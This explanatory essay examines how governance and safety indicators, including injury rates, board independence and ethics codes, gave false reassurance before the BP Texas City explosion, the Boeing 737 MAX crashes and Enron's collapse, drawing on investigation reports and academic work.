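# Firms whose strong governance indicators preceded major safety failures

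## What are governance indicators, and when do they mislead?

People who cannot watch a company directly judge it by signs, such as who sits on its board, whether it has an ethics code and how often its workers get hurt. In three cases the signs were good and a disaster followed. In July 2004 managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, told the visiting head of BP's refining business that the site's injury rate was its "best ever". Eight months later an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Boeing had a distinguished and mostly independent board when two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, had a written ethics code and a board that the business press ranked among the best in the United States before it went bankrupt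 in December 2001.

A governance indicator is a sign of oversight that people can see or count, such as an independent board, an ethics code, a safety committee or a published safety policy. (An independent director has no job at the company and no large business tie to it.) A safety indicator is a number used to judge how safe an operation is, such as its injury rate or the share of safety repairs finished on time. In practice the two overlap. BP wrote its injury figures into managers' contracts, plant goals and bonus schemes, so those figures also became a tool of oversight.

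### Who relies on the signs

Almost nobody who depends on a company's safety can inspect it, since an investor may hold shares in dozens of firms and a regulator has more plants than inspectors. Before the Texas City explosion, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, had few staff trained to examine a refinery's processes, and it aimed its national inspection effort at sites with high injury rates. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, concluded that this focus had drawn attention away from rarer, larger accidents. A low injury rate therefore both reassured people and made a planned inspection less likely.

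Insurers and courts judge firms by signs too. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) noted that insurers and courts come to regard large employers as negligent if they arrange no medical care for their workers, and that these employers then face higher premiums and legal liability. After Enron's collapse Senator Joseph Lieberman, in a statement on the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, spoke of breakdowns at several links of an "oversight chain", naming the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, along with government watchdogs, stock analysts and rating agencies. Such a chain is weak because each overseer can take the others' approval as further evidence that a firm is well run.

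Boards also rely on signs. Independent directors don't work at the company, and most of what they know about it comes from its managers. John Duncan, the former chair of the executive committee of Enron's board, told a Senate hearing that others had withheld key financial information from the directors (CNNMoney, 2002). His defence was self-interested, but even if it was true, the board's reputation was still a poor indicator, because outsiders were trusting directors who did not know what was going on.

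### Routine risk and catastrophic risk

Routine risk is the risk of frequent, limited harms, such as a worker's fall from a ladder. Catastrophic risk is the risk of rare but very harmful events, such as a refinery explosion. Industry makes a similar distinction between personal safety, the prevention of injuries to individual workers from everyday hazards, and process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants that handle dangerous materials. When the Chemical Safety Board published its findings on Texas City, its chair, Carolyn Merritt, told reporters that BP had measured its safety record by injuries to individuals, which meant "slips, falls, and vehicle accidents" (Oil & Gas Journal, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

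The standard American measure of personal safety is the recordable injury rate, which is the number of recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year, with a full-time year taken as 2,000 hours. A site with 1,000 full-time workers and seven recorded cases in a year has a rate of 0.7. The rate doesn't reflect how severe each case was. OSHA's version excludes deaths. BP's version counted a death the same as an injury, so fifteen deaths would have raised the rate as much as fifteen cuts that needed stitches.

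Indicators also differ in timing. A lagging indicator, such as last year's injury count, measures harms or failures that have already happened. A leading indicator, such as the share of equipment inspections that crews complete by the due date, measures whether a safeguard is working before anything has gone wrong. The Chemical Safety Board classed near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, as lagging indicators because a near miss is evidence that some protection has already failed. Good practice in the process industries calls for both leading and lagging indicators.

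Whether an indicator is leading or lagging is separate from the type of risk it measures. A count of flammable gas leaks is a lagging indicator of catastrophic risk, while the share of scaffolds that passed inspection this month is a leading indicator of routine risk. Replacing injury counts with leading indicators therefore does not help a company prevent explosions if the new indicators also measure routine risks. Leading indicators can also be inaccurate, since a form can show an inspection as complete when nobody carried it out.

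### Three ways a good sign can mislead

An indicator can be accurate and still mislead, because it may measure a different hazard from the one that does the damage. Workers' falls depend largely on ladders, footwear and habits, while refinery explosions depend on things like valves, alarms and the upkeep of old equipment. A company can therefore reduce falls while its risk of an explosion grows. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the very low injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery had misled the company about process safety. The Board also learned from a BP vice president that executives had considered intervening at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved.

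A governance indicator can also show that a board or committee exists without showing what it examines. Companies publish their directors' names and careers but keep board agendas and minutes private. In 2021, a Delaware Court of Chancery judge let a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors go forward. She held that the shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board set up no means of overseeing safety before the first 737 MAX crash and ignored red flags after it, as The D&O Diary (2021) reported. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish them. The case still illustrates the limits of board independence as an indicator, since independence is evidence that directors are free of management's influence but not that any of them asks whether the aircraft is safe.

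Finally, a governance indicator can be a rule that the people in charge may waive. Enron's code restricted conflicts of interest, but its directors waived the restriction so that the chief financial officer could run partnerships that did business with the company. Someone reading the code would have seen the restriction but not the waivers, which were in the board's minutes. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, lists "inappropriate conflicts of interest" among its findings on the board.

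A company can fit more than one of these categories. BP is the example of the wrong-hazard problem because its managers relied on the injury rate. But the existence of its board also proved little, since no member was responsible for checking the company's programmes for preventing major accidents.

### Structure for show

Meyer and Rowan explained organisations' departments, policies and committees by the legitimacy they bring. The usual explanation was that these structures coordinate the work, but earlier researchers had already found a wide gap between organisation charts and daily practice. Meyer and Rowan argued that a society comes to treat certain structures as the marks of a properly run organisation. An organisation that adopts them gains trust, credit and some protection from charges of negligence, whether or not the structures do anything. Their examples include No Smoking signs,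 which a company needs in order to avoid such charges even if nobody enforces them, and economic analyses that perhaps no one in the firm reads or believes. These analyses still reassure investors, and after a failure managers can cite them as proof that they followed prudent procedures.

When a general rule doesn't suit a particular job, an organisation that follows it to the letter does the job worse, but one that drops it loses its standing. The stable solution, on their account, is "decoupling", in which the organisation keeps the formal structure but lets the work proceed independently of it. It then has a reason to avoid close inspection, which might reveal the gap. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies tend to accept credentials at face value, because doing so makes for more stable relations than inspection does. The result is ceremonial compliance, meaning rules, bodies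 or paperwork that exist for show and do not change what the organisation does.

Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations in the same industry will look alike on paper, because they copy the same approved structures, but will differ a good deal in practice. If they are right, indicators based on those structures cannot separate a careful firm from a careless one. They argue that this applies less to car makers, whose performance counts for more than their formal structure because customers and governments can inspect a car. Formal structure matters more for schools, whose graduates cannot be inspected in the same way. Oil companies and aircraft makers also sell products that can be inspected, but their protection against a rare disaster is more like education, because on an ordinary day a safe refinery and a dangerous one both deliver petrol.

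The 1977 article presents a theory with illustrations. It proposes tests for others to carry out and does not estimate how common decoupling is. Meyer and Rowan thought the confidence people place in such structures was "in no way fraudulent", and they took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations do better or worse overall.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec examined lower legal penalties as a motive for adopting compliance programmes, which the sociologists had only touched on. Under the 1991 federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, a judge multiplies a base fine by a factor between 0.05 and 4, depending on how culpable the organisation was. A company with an "effective" compliance programme (a written code, training, monitoring, a way to report violations, a senior person in charge) can cut its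 fine by up to 60 percent. Krawiec argued that the outward features of such a programme are "easily mimicked", while courts and regulators struggle to tell whether it works, especially after the event. A firm that profits from misconduct can therefore adopt these features and continue the misconduct. Honest firms also have to pay for them to avoid harsher treatment.

One figure in Krawiec's footnotes seems to count against her argument. Only two organisations received a lighter sentence for having an effective programme between 1994 and 2001, so there is little sign that judges were easy to fool. Krawiec replied that the incentive works earlier, when companies decide what to set up. She cited a 2000 survey of ethics officers in which 53 percent said the guidelines had a lot of influence on their organisation's commitment to ethics. The survey is decent evidence that companies respond to the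 prospect of a lighter sentence, but much weaker evidence that the programmes they set up lack substance. She based that claim on a small and mixed set of studies, in which many of the sounder ones found no effect on conduct. She also wrote that most managers no doubt want to prevent violations.

Her account fits what happened after Enron fairly well. The New York Stock Exchange approved a rule requiring listed companies to adopt and publish a code of conduct, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies to disclose whether they had an ethics code for their senior financial officers. Enron already had a code, as did more than 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies by their own report, so having one did little to distinguish a company. In response to the Boeing ruling, lawyers at Holland & Knight gave similar advice in *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements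 in Caremark Cases* (2021), telling boards to review the oversight duties in their charters. Such a review may lead to closer oversight, or it may only improve the charter.

Ceremony does not explain everything, though. Managers at BP worked hard to bring down the injury rate, but it measured the wrong hazard. The theory better fits the refinery's paperwork. Staff had checked off the safety analysis for the trailers in which most of the victims were working, although nobody had done a significant study of the hazard. The two problems need different remedies. A company that measures the wrong hazard needs another indicator, but where the paperwork doesn't reflect the work, new indicators won't either, and somebody has to inspect the work itself.

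### When a good sign counts as misleading

Hindsight can make almost any indicator look misleading, so a case should meet three conditions before it counts: people could see the indicator before the failure, someone relied on it, and the failure occurred in an area the indicator did not cover. The first condition prevents critics from searching the record afterwards for whichever indicator looks most ironic. The second excludes favorable indicators that everyone ignored, since they misled nobody. The third excludes false indicators, such as an injury rate from a company that hides its injuries, and bad luck, where a safeguard that the indicator did cover breaks anyway.

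BP meets the conditions most clearly, because executives acted on the injury rate and the explosion was a failure of process safety. Boeing's board composition was public, but it is harder to show who relied on it and for what decision, and the claim that the board neglected safety comes from a lawsuit. Enron's collapse was financial, so it is not evidence about physical safety. It belongs here because its code of ethics and its board are the same indicators that companies with dangerous products display. Enron's accounts were misstated, which makes them false indicators rather than misleading ones in the sense used here.

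All three companies are famous because they failed. Their cases can show how a strong governance indicator comes to mislead, but not how often this happens, because estimating that would also require looking at firms that had the same indicators and no disaster.

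## Why did BP's low injury rate give no warning of the Texas City explosion?

BP's Texas City refinery was the third largest in the United States, and BP had owned it only since merging with the American oil company Amoco in 1999. After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, so there is an unusually full record of what BP's managers saw beforehand and what they did about it.

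### How the tower overflowed

On the morning of 23 March 2005, after a maintenance shutdown, operators restarted a unit that made high-octane ingredients for petrol. The accident began in a 170-foot distillation tower, which used heat to separate a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier parts. The written procedure required operators to drain the heavier part to storage as fresh liquid came in. After a poor handover between shifts and a misunderstanding, apparently over which storage tanks were full, the operator at the control board kept the drain valve shut. The pumps filled the tower for more than three hours.

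The operator had little reliable information about the liquid level in the tower. The level gauge covered only a five-foot stretch near the bottom, and once the liquid rose above that range, the reading drifted down. At 1:04 p.m. the gauge showed about 8 feet when the liquid was at 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed during the night without anyone noticing. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been unusable for several years. Supervisors knew before the startup that the gauge needed repair, but decided there was no time to fix it until afterwards.

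At 1:14 the liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that led down to three relief valves. The weight of the liquid in the pipe pushed the valves open for six minutes, and almost 52,000 gallons flowed through them towards a blowdown drum, a vessel that catches emergency discharges. The drum's stack opened into the air and had no flare to burn off what came out. A geyser of liquid rose about 20 feet above the stack, fell, evaporated and spread as a cloud. An idling diesel truck parked 25 feet from the drum probably ignited the cloud. The explosion killed 15 contract workers and injured another 180 people. The workers who died were in and around office trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum, and none of them was needed for the startup.

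Much of this had happened before. In 15 of the unit's 19 startups from April 2000 onwards, the liquid rose above the gauge's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The unit's blowdown system had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, six of which released a vapour cloud at or near ground level. Amoco and BP investigated only two of these eight as safety incidents. Injury counts miss such events because an overfilled tower or a vapour cloud normally hurts nobody if there is no fire.

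### What the rate could register

The recordable injury rate converts a site's injury count into a figure that managers can compare with other sites of any size:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{recorded cases} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 2,000 hours each. Suppose a site's workers put in 4 million hours in a year, about 2,000 full-time jobs, and 20 of them have a recordable injury. The rate is 20 × 200,000 ÷ 4,000,000, or 1.0. If one other worker dies, BP's version of the rate rises only to 1.05, and OSHA's stays at 1.0.

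The injury rate responds to a disaster only after people have been hurt. Of the 180 people injured in the explosion, 66 needed medical treatment or had to miss work or do restricted work. The other 114 needed only first aid, which does not count as a recordable injury. If the 15 deaths and 66 serious injuries had happened at the imaginary site, the rate there would have risen from 1.0 to 5.05.

The recordable injury rate counts a death the same as a minor injury. This helps explain why Texas City's rate was a third of the industry average just before the explosion, although three workers had died there in 2004. One was a contractor who fell inside a tower in May. The other two died in September, when hot water and steam burst from a pipe that they believed was safe to open.

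The reported rate may also have been somewhat too low. In their plan for 2005, the site's safety staff listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk. The CSB's argument did not depend on undercounting, though, and an exact count would not have predicted explosions any better.

### Two sets of evidence

By March 2005 BP held two bodies of evidence about the refinery, which the CSB pieced together from internal presentations, emails and audits.

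| Reassuring | Alarming |
|---|---|
| July 2004: site managers report a "best ever" recordable injury rate to the visiting head of refining and marketing | 2002 to 2004: incidents in which material escaped from the equipment rise from 399 to 607 a year |
| Recordable injury rate is a third of the industry average | 2002 to 2004: share of process-safety actions that the site closes falls from 95 to 79 percent, against a target of 90 |
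| 2004: staff log 48,000 observations under a programme on safe behaviour | 2004: three major accidents, with three deaths and a $30 million fire |
| March 2005: the site's head credits supervisors' safety efforts for higher bonuses | January 2005: a survey by the consultants Telos finds widespread fear of a catastrophe |
| 17 March 2005: he tells supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever" | 15 March 2005: the site's safety plan warns that the refinery will likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" |

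A rise in reported leaks is weak evidence on its own, because it can simply mean that people have become better at reporting them. But the condition of the equipment also suggested a problem. In 2004 the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the country for mechanical availability, which measures how much of the time a plant is fit to run.

The process-safety actions were repairs and other fixes prompted by audits, hazard reviews and accident investigations. The refinery's process-safety manager said that the closure rate had fallen since 2003, when BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses. His explanation is plausible, but budgets were also tight in those years and nobody separated the two effects. The site did far worse on actions from accident investigations than on the rest, closing only a third of them by the end of 2004.

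The forecast that someone would be killed within 18 months was a weak warning of what happened. It did not mention an explosion, and 23 workers had died at the refinery in 30 years, or about three every four years, so a death in that period would have been close to normal. The site's health and safety manager came closer to predicting the disaster in an email of 20 February 2005, writing that the refinery was "on the verge of something bigger happening".

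The Telos survey is the best evidence of the five because it covered the people who ran the equipment. The site's head commissioned it in late 2004 to learn the "brutal facts" about safety there. Researchers from the Telos Group, which advises companies on safety culture, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, including 69 supervisors. In January 2005 they reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and they had never seen such worry among those "closest to the valve". Workers thought that managers were "too worried about seat belts". Senior contractors, who also worked at other plants in the area, pointed out hazards that they said those plants did not have.

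Telos also offered an explanation. Managers were judged on injuries and the budget during their own time in the job, but the consequences of putting off repairs might come later, on "someone else's watch". Texas City had gone through nine plant managers since 1997, so a manager there could reasonably expect to be gone before neglected equipment failed. The consultants wrote this two months before the explosion, and the refinery's leaders accepted the findings.

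### Who relied on the rate

The refinery managers' bonuses depended partly on the injury rate. In BP's bonus scheme for the site, cost measures counted for 50 percent and safety for 10 percent, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. The refinery's process-safety group kept better figures, such as whether crews had inspected equipment and tested relief valves, but none of them counted towards bonuses or managers' performance contracts.

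Relying on the injury rate also steered BP's remedies towards workers' behaviour. In 2001 managers predicted that a worker would die within three or four years unless safety improved. They blamed 90 percent of injuries on unsafe acts and asked workers to take a larger part in a programme of watching one another at work. In 2004 they expanded the programme and trained nearly all employees in it, but it seldom covered equipment or management's decisions. After the deaths that year, BP responded by enforcing work rules more strictly under programmes named "Compliance Delivery" and "Just Culture", even though the site's head had reviewed the fatal steam accident and found that nobody had broken a rule.

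BP's refining executives in London approved this focus on personal safety. In July 2004, site managers told the head of refining and marketing that they would rely on people and procedures instead of new hardware where possible. They acknowledged that this left staff working within a "shrinking margin for human error". The vice president responsible for health and safety in refining told the CSB that improving injury rates had kept executives from intervening. This account is the most direct evidence that the injury rate affected a decision.

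BP's directors received incomplete safety reports. Company policy required the head of each refinery to report on safety to the group chief executive every year. In practice, the staff of the vice president for refining merged these reports, and other managers then condensed them further. The version for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety but left out that year's three major accidents at Texas City and the three deaths. The reports to the board's ethics and environment committee also omitted the accidents. The low injury rate does not explain these omissions. BP's rules required reports of deaths, so the information existed, and someone left it out as the reports were passed up.

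After an explosion killed 23 workers at the Phillips 66 petrochemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, OSHA learned that injury rates can fail to show the risk of a catastrophe. In a report to the President the next year, the agency noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures, and it committed to considering the risk of catastrophe when choosing which sites to inspect. Yet from 1995 to March 2005, federal OSHA made no planned inspections of oil refineries under its main programme for enforcing the process-safety rules. It made one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, under a separate local programme.

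In the 20 years before the explosion, ten workers died at the refinery and OSHA collected $77,860 in penalties there. After the explosion, its inspectors found 301 violations that they classed as egregious and wilful, and BP paid a $21 million fine, the largest in the agency's history at the time. Inspectors could evidently find process hazards when they looked for them. A shortage of trained staff partly explains OSHA's earlier absence, but the British regulator inspected each of Britain's nine refineries in detail every year, with specialist teams that spent 80 to 150 days on each.

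### The lesson from Grangemouth

BP had already had a warning at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, which had three serious incidents in 2000, including a large fire. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, reported in 2003 that BP's loose, decentralised management had prevented it from developing a consistent strategy for preventing major accidents. The regulator also urged directors of all companies to monitor such risks themselves. BP's own inquiry found that managers had focused on cutting costs in the short term, partly because their performance contracts rewarded it.

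In 2004, a year before the explosion, three senior BP engineers published an article on the lessons of Grangemouth. They wrote that preventing major accidents needs a programme separate from ordinary workplace safety, and that measures like days away from work, the kind Texas City used as its headline safety figure, "do not provide a good indication of process safety performance". One of the three was the refinery's own process-safety manager.

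Amoco had run a central process-safety group that answered to a senior vice president, but BP broke it up after the merger and spread its duties across the company. In October 2000, BP's chief executive told staff that the company would learn from the accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland. BP's leaders passed the lessons on to the refineries but did not check whether the refineries had changed anything. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later found that a number of managers, including top executives, knew little about the lessons.

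### Five refineries and an oil rig

In August 2005 the CSB asked BP's directors to set up an independent inquiry into all five of the company's American refineries, to find out whether the failings at Texas City were confined to that plant. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, former Secretary of State James Baker. Its members included Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineering professor who specialized in system safety, and Glenn Erwin, who monitored refinery safety for the workers' union.

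In findings that the CSB quotes, the Baker Panel reported substantial weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries. It also concluded that relying too heavily on injury rates had weakened BP's perception of process risks. Four of the refineries had these weaknesses without a disaster on the scale of Texas City, which makes bad luck and bad local management less convincing as complete explanations. It also means that a weak process-safety system can run for years without a catastrophe. The panel warned that time without an accident may itself breed complacency, and that "people can forget to be afraid".

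The panel examined only BP, so it could not say whether other companies did better, but its members said they doubted that the problems were confined to BP. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, credits that remark with prompting many refining and chemical companies to improve, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025).

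The technical lesson of Texas City spread slowly within BP. In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, operators starting up a unit at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another distillation tower. The tower's outlet valve was closed and its newly installed level gauge had failed. Liquid got into the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces.

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that the contractor Transocean owned and operated. The explosion and fire killed 11 workers. Managers from both companies had flown out to the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury (one that keeps someone off work). The Chemical Safety Board, which had also investigated Texas City, concluded that in both cases the companies had followed injury figures closely and paid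 much less attention to the safeguards against a major accident.

It is unclear how much BP had reformed by the time of the blowout. The CSB credits BP's board with appointing several directors to oversee process safety, and the company also began tracking fires, leaks, spills and overdue inspections. But the CSB did not sign off its recommendation on process-safety indicators until January 2013, or the one on directors with refinery expertise until May 2016. Those dates record when the CSB was satisfied, so BP may have made some of the changes before the blowout. The industry's first standard for process-safety indicators, which covered refineries and petrochemical plants, came out in the same month as the blowout.

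It is also unclear how far the reforms applied outside refining. The CSB and the Baker Panel had both addressed BP's refineries, but the well belonged to the exploration business. In 2004, BP's internal auditors reviewed audits of 35 business units, in exploration as well as refining, and reported that units did not understand or address major hazards.

Deepwater Horizon is weaker evidence than Texas City about the injury rate itself. The crew's safety record belonged mostly to Transocean, and nobody has pointed to a decision that BP made because of it. But the two companies still thought the record worth celebrating five years after Texas City.

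### Was the injury rate a cause or an excuse?

A sceptic could still doubt that the injury rate did any harm, because BP received blunt warnings from other sources. In 2002 a new site director thought the refinery was "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident", citing more than 80 releases of oil and gas in two years. It rated the site's personal safety as excellent but its process safety as deficient, and BP shared it with executives in London that year.

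Spending cuts explain much of what happened next. A follow-up analysis found that capital spending at the refinery had fallen by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending by 41 percent over roughly the same years. In October 2002 BP's head of refining declared a financial "crisis mode" and told the refineries to curb their spending. That year engineers proposed connecting the blowdown drum to a flare, and managers picked a cheaper option. Another project might have removed the hazard, but its budget grew from $6 million to $89 million, and in 2003 managers cancelled the work planned for that unit. Late in 2004, after three deaths, BP's refining leaders asked for another 25 percent cut. The site's head objected and got less than half of the cut reversed.

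None of those decisions needed a good injury rate to justify it. This makes the vice president's account of why executives held back less reliable. He gave it to investigators after 15 people had died, and being misled by the figures reflects better on executives than not wanting to spend the money.

The executives had also seen evidence of the refinery's poor condition, so the low injury rate had not hidden it from them. In February 2005, five weeks before the explosion, two of BP's vice presidents for refining came to Houston for a presentation by the refinery's managers. The managers covered the three deaths, the Telos findings and the poor record on process-safety actions, and graded the refinery's mechanical availability a "D". They asked for $41 million of the cuts to be restored in the following year's budget.

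BP put so much effort into safety that it is hard to argue it simply ignored its warnings. The site's managers trained nearly the whole workforce, logged 48,000 observations in a year and commissioned a survey likely to embarrass them. BP's leaders responded to the deaths by meeting the site's head repeatedly and approving new programmes. Companies that only want an excuse usually do less. But the effort went mainly into workers' behaviour, where improvements could show up in the injury rate, and much less went into the process units. The injury rate was not the only source of this misdirection. The 2002 study proposed $235 million of maintenance spending, mostly on docks, tanks and utilities, and set no sum for the process units.

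OSHA's conduct is also evidence against the sceptic's view. The agency had no refinery budget to protect, yet relying on injury rates also led it to focus on the wrong places. Its shortage of inspectors makes the comparison with BP less clear, however.

Cost-cutting probably explains why the tower had a faulty gauge and the drum had no flare, and both problems would have existed whatever BP measured. The injury rate probably better explains why so much safety work missed the process units, and why executives who had seen the Telos findings could still have "high praise" for the site's safety efforts. Many programmes and bonus rules are evidence that safety work was misdirected. The claim that the rate stopped executives from intervening rests mainly on one vice president's word, and a different indicator might not have changed their minds in February 2005, because the slides already included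 more informative figures.

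## What did Boeing's board oversee before the 737 MAX crashes?

Shareholders who later sued Boeing's directors alleged that the board received no regular reports on the safety of the company's aircraft, whereas BP's directors received refinery safety reports from which managers had left out the worst news. The fullest account of what Boeing's board did is in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware ruling by Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn that let the shareholders' suit go forward.

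### What an outsider saw in 2018

In October 2018 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, also chaired its board, but outsiders held nearly all the other seats. They included Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral; Caroline Kennedy, a former ambassador to Japan; and Lawrence Kellner, who had run Continental Airlines. But shareholders complained that Boeing gave long-term seats to political insiders and to executives whose expertise was financial. Kenneth Duberstein, a lobbyist, had been a director since 1997 and had led the independent directors from 2005 until April 2018.

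The board had five standing committees, and its audit committee was responsible for evaluating how Boeing assessed and managed risk. The chief ethics and compliance officer reported to both that committee and the chief executive. Structures like these earn credit in governance ratings, which score companies on factors such as board independence.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety in the United States, certified the 737 MAX in 2017. By then it was Boeing's fastest-selling aircraft, with more than 4,000 orders from airlines and leasing companies.

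However, some public evidence suggested safety problems at Boeing. In 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 Dreamliner after a series of battery fires, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested the battery system properly. In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay the FAA $12 million over failures in quality control and safety procedures, and it faced up to $24 million more if it did not carry out a five-year programme of changes. The shareholders also counted 20 FAA safety violations by Boeing between 2000 and 2020, against three by Airbus. These counts are hard to compare because the FAA supervises Boeing's factories directly, while European regulators do most of that work for Airbus.

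### A single sensor

Boeing built the 737 MAX by putting larger, more efficient engines on an existing design. The new engines tended to tilt the nose up in flight, so engineers added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one external sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157 more. In both cases MCAS responded to a false sensor reading by repeatedly forcing the nose down. Boeing's manuals had given pilots no real description of the system.

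People inside Boeing had seen parts of the problem. In 2013 engineers proposed a feature from the Dreamliner that would detect a false reading, but managers rejected it because of its cost and the extra pilot training. MCAS originally needed both a steep angle and a high vertical acceleration to activate, but during flight tests in 2016 Boeing changed it so that the angle alone could activate it at low speed. Boeing's analysts calculated that a malfunction could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but they assumed pilots would respond within four, so they rated a hazardous event as almost inconceivable.

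### Boeing's part in its own certification

The FAA delegates much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer. It authorises some Boeing employees to check Boeing's designs on its behalf. Boeing also presented the MAX as a derivative of the previous 737, so the FAA needed to certify only the differences between the two.

The less the MAX differed from earlier 737s, the less training pilots would need. Boeing wanted the FAA to accept a tablet course because simulator training would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines and less competitive with Airbus's A320neo. According to the shareholders who sued Boeing's directors, the company never updated the safety assessment it sent the FAA in 2014, although a 2016 change made the MCAS flight-control software much more likely to act. The FAA deleted all information about MCAS from its final report on pilot training in July 2017.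 In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the United States during the FAA's review of pilot training.

The shareholders said that the schedule drove many of these choices. Boeing was months behind Airbus, and one account called the engineers' pace "frenetic". A September 2020 report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also described heavy financial pressure to compete with the A320neo, cut costs and keep the programme on schedule. It concluded that the FAA's delegation of certification to Boeing created inherent conflicts of interest.

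The FAA's approval was the sign of the MAX's safety that people most clearly relied on. Countries with fast-growing airlines followed the FAA's lead on safety. When Lion Air and another Indonesian airline, Garuda, asked for simulator training, Boeing pressed them to accept a computer course instead, pointing out that regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and China had accepted it. Boeing's directors also relied on the FAA, and their lawyers later argued that the board had overseen the aircraft's safety by following the FAA's review. But the FAA depended on what Boeing's staff told it, so the airlines and the directors were both indirectly relying on the same group of people inside Boeing.

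In the terms used for BP's injury rate, the 737 MAX's certificate was a false indicator, because it covered the flight controls and the FAA had issued it on incomplete information. The board's membership was public and accurate, so it is a better example of a misleading indicator.

### The Caremark duty

Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what its directors owe the company. In 1996 a judge of the state's Court of Chancery held, in a case about the health-care company Caremark, that directors must make a good-faith effort to learn of serious legal violations inside their company. Directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any system that reports such violations to them, or by setting one up and knowingly ignoring its warnings. They breach it only if they know they are failing in their duty, so even gross carelessness is not enough.

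This kind of suit belongs to the company, which suffered the loss, and the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can take over the claim only if they allege specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not judge it impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. Zurn's two Boeing rulings dealt with this preliminary question, and neither followed a trial.

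In June 2019, after both crashes, the Delaware Supreme Court applied directors' duty of oversight to product safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The case concerned an ice-cream maker whose listeria-contaminated products had killed three customers. Its managers had met some food-safety regulations, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The court held that directors must be especially rigorous in overseeing risks that are "mission critical" to the business, and that nominal compliance with regulations did not show that a board was monitoring safety.

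### What reached the directors

No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and none of the committees' charters, which define their duties, mentioned it. The audit committee concentrated on financial risk. According to a shareholder complaint, the word "safety" never came up in the committee's work on the 737 MAX between the start of development and the grounding of the fleet in 2019. The board approved the aircraft in August 2011, and three people at the meeting said no director asked whether larger engines would affect its safety. John Briggs, a director who retired that year, said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

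Boeing's internal body for safety concerns, the Safety Review Board, was made up of middle managers and had no reporting line to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the programme that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". His complaint did not reach the board of directors. It was about an overstretched factory, so it would not have alerted them to the problems with MCAS, but the same factory later delivered an aircraft with missing bolts.

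Managers did brief the directors on workplace safety, with presentations on a programme called "Go for Zero" and statistics on injuries to Boeing's staff. After the second crash, Muilenburg added safety figures to his monthly report to the board for the first time, covering lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses. Like BP's executives, Boeing's directors were getting figures on personal safety, which could not have shown them that an aircraft was dangerous.

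The most damaging evidence against the board comes from the months between the crashes. Muilenburg first wrote to the directors a week after the Lion Air crash and did not mention MCAS. When *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 12 November that Boeing had withheld information about the system, he told the directors the article was "categorically false". They first met about the crash on 23 November, in an optional phone call with no minutes. At their December meeting, they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters.

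By then the FAA had estimated that, unless MCAS was corrected, the fleet would suffer a fatal crash every two to three years on average. Boeing's own assessment was consistent with that figure, but managers kept assuring the board that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019 the directors formally decided to put off any investigation until the regulators had finished theirs. Muilenburg told them that month that Boeing's shares had closed at a record high. The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than four weeks later.

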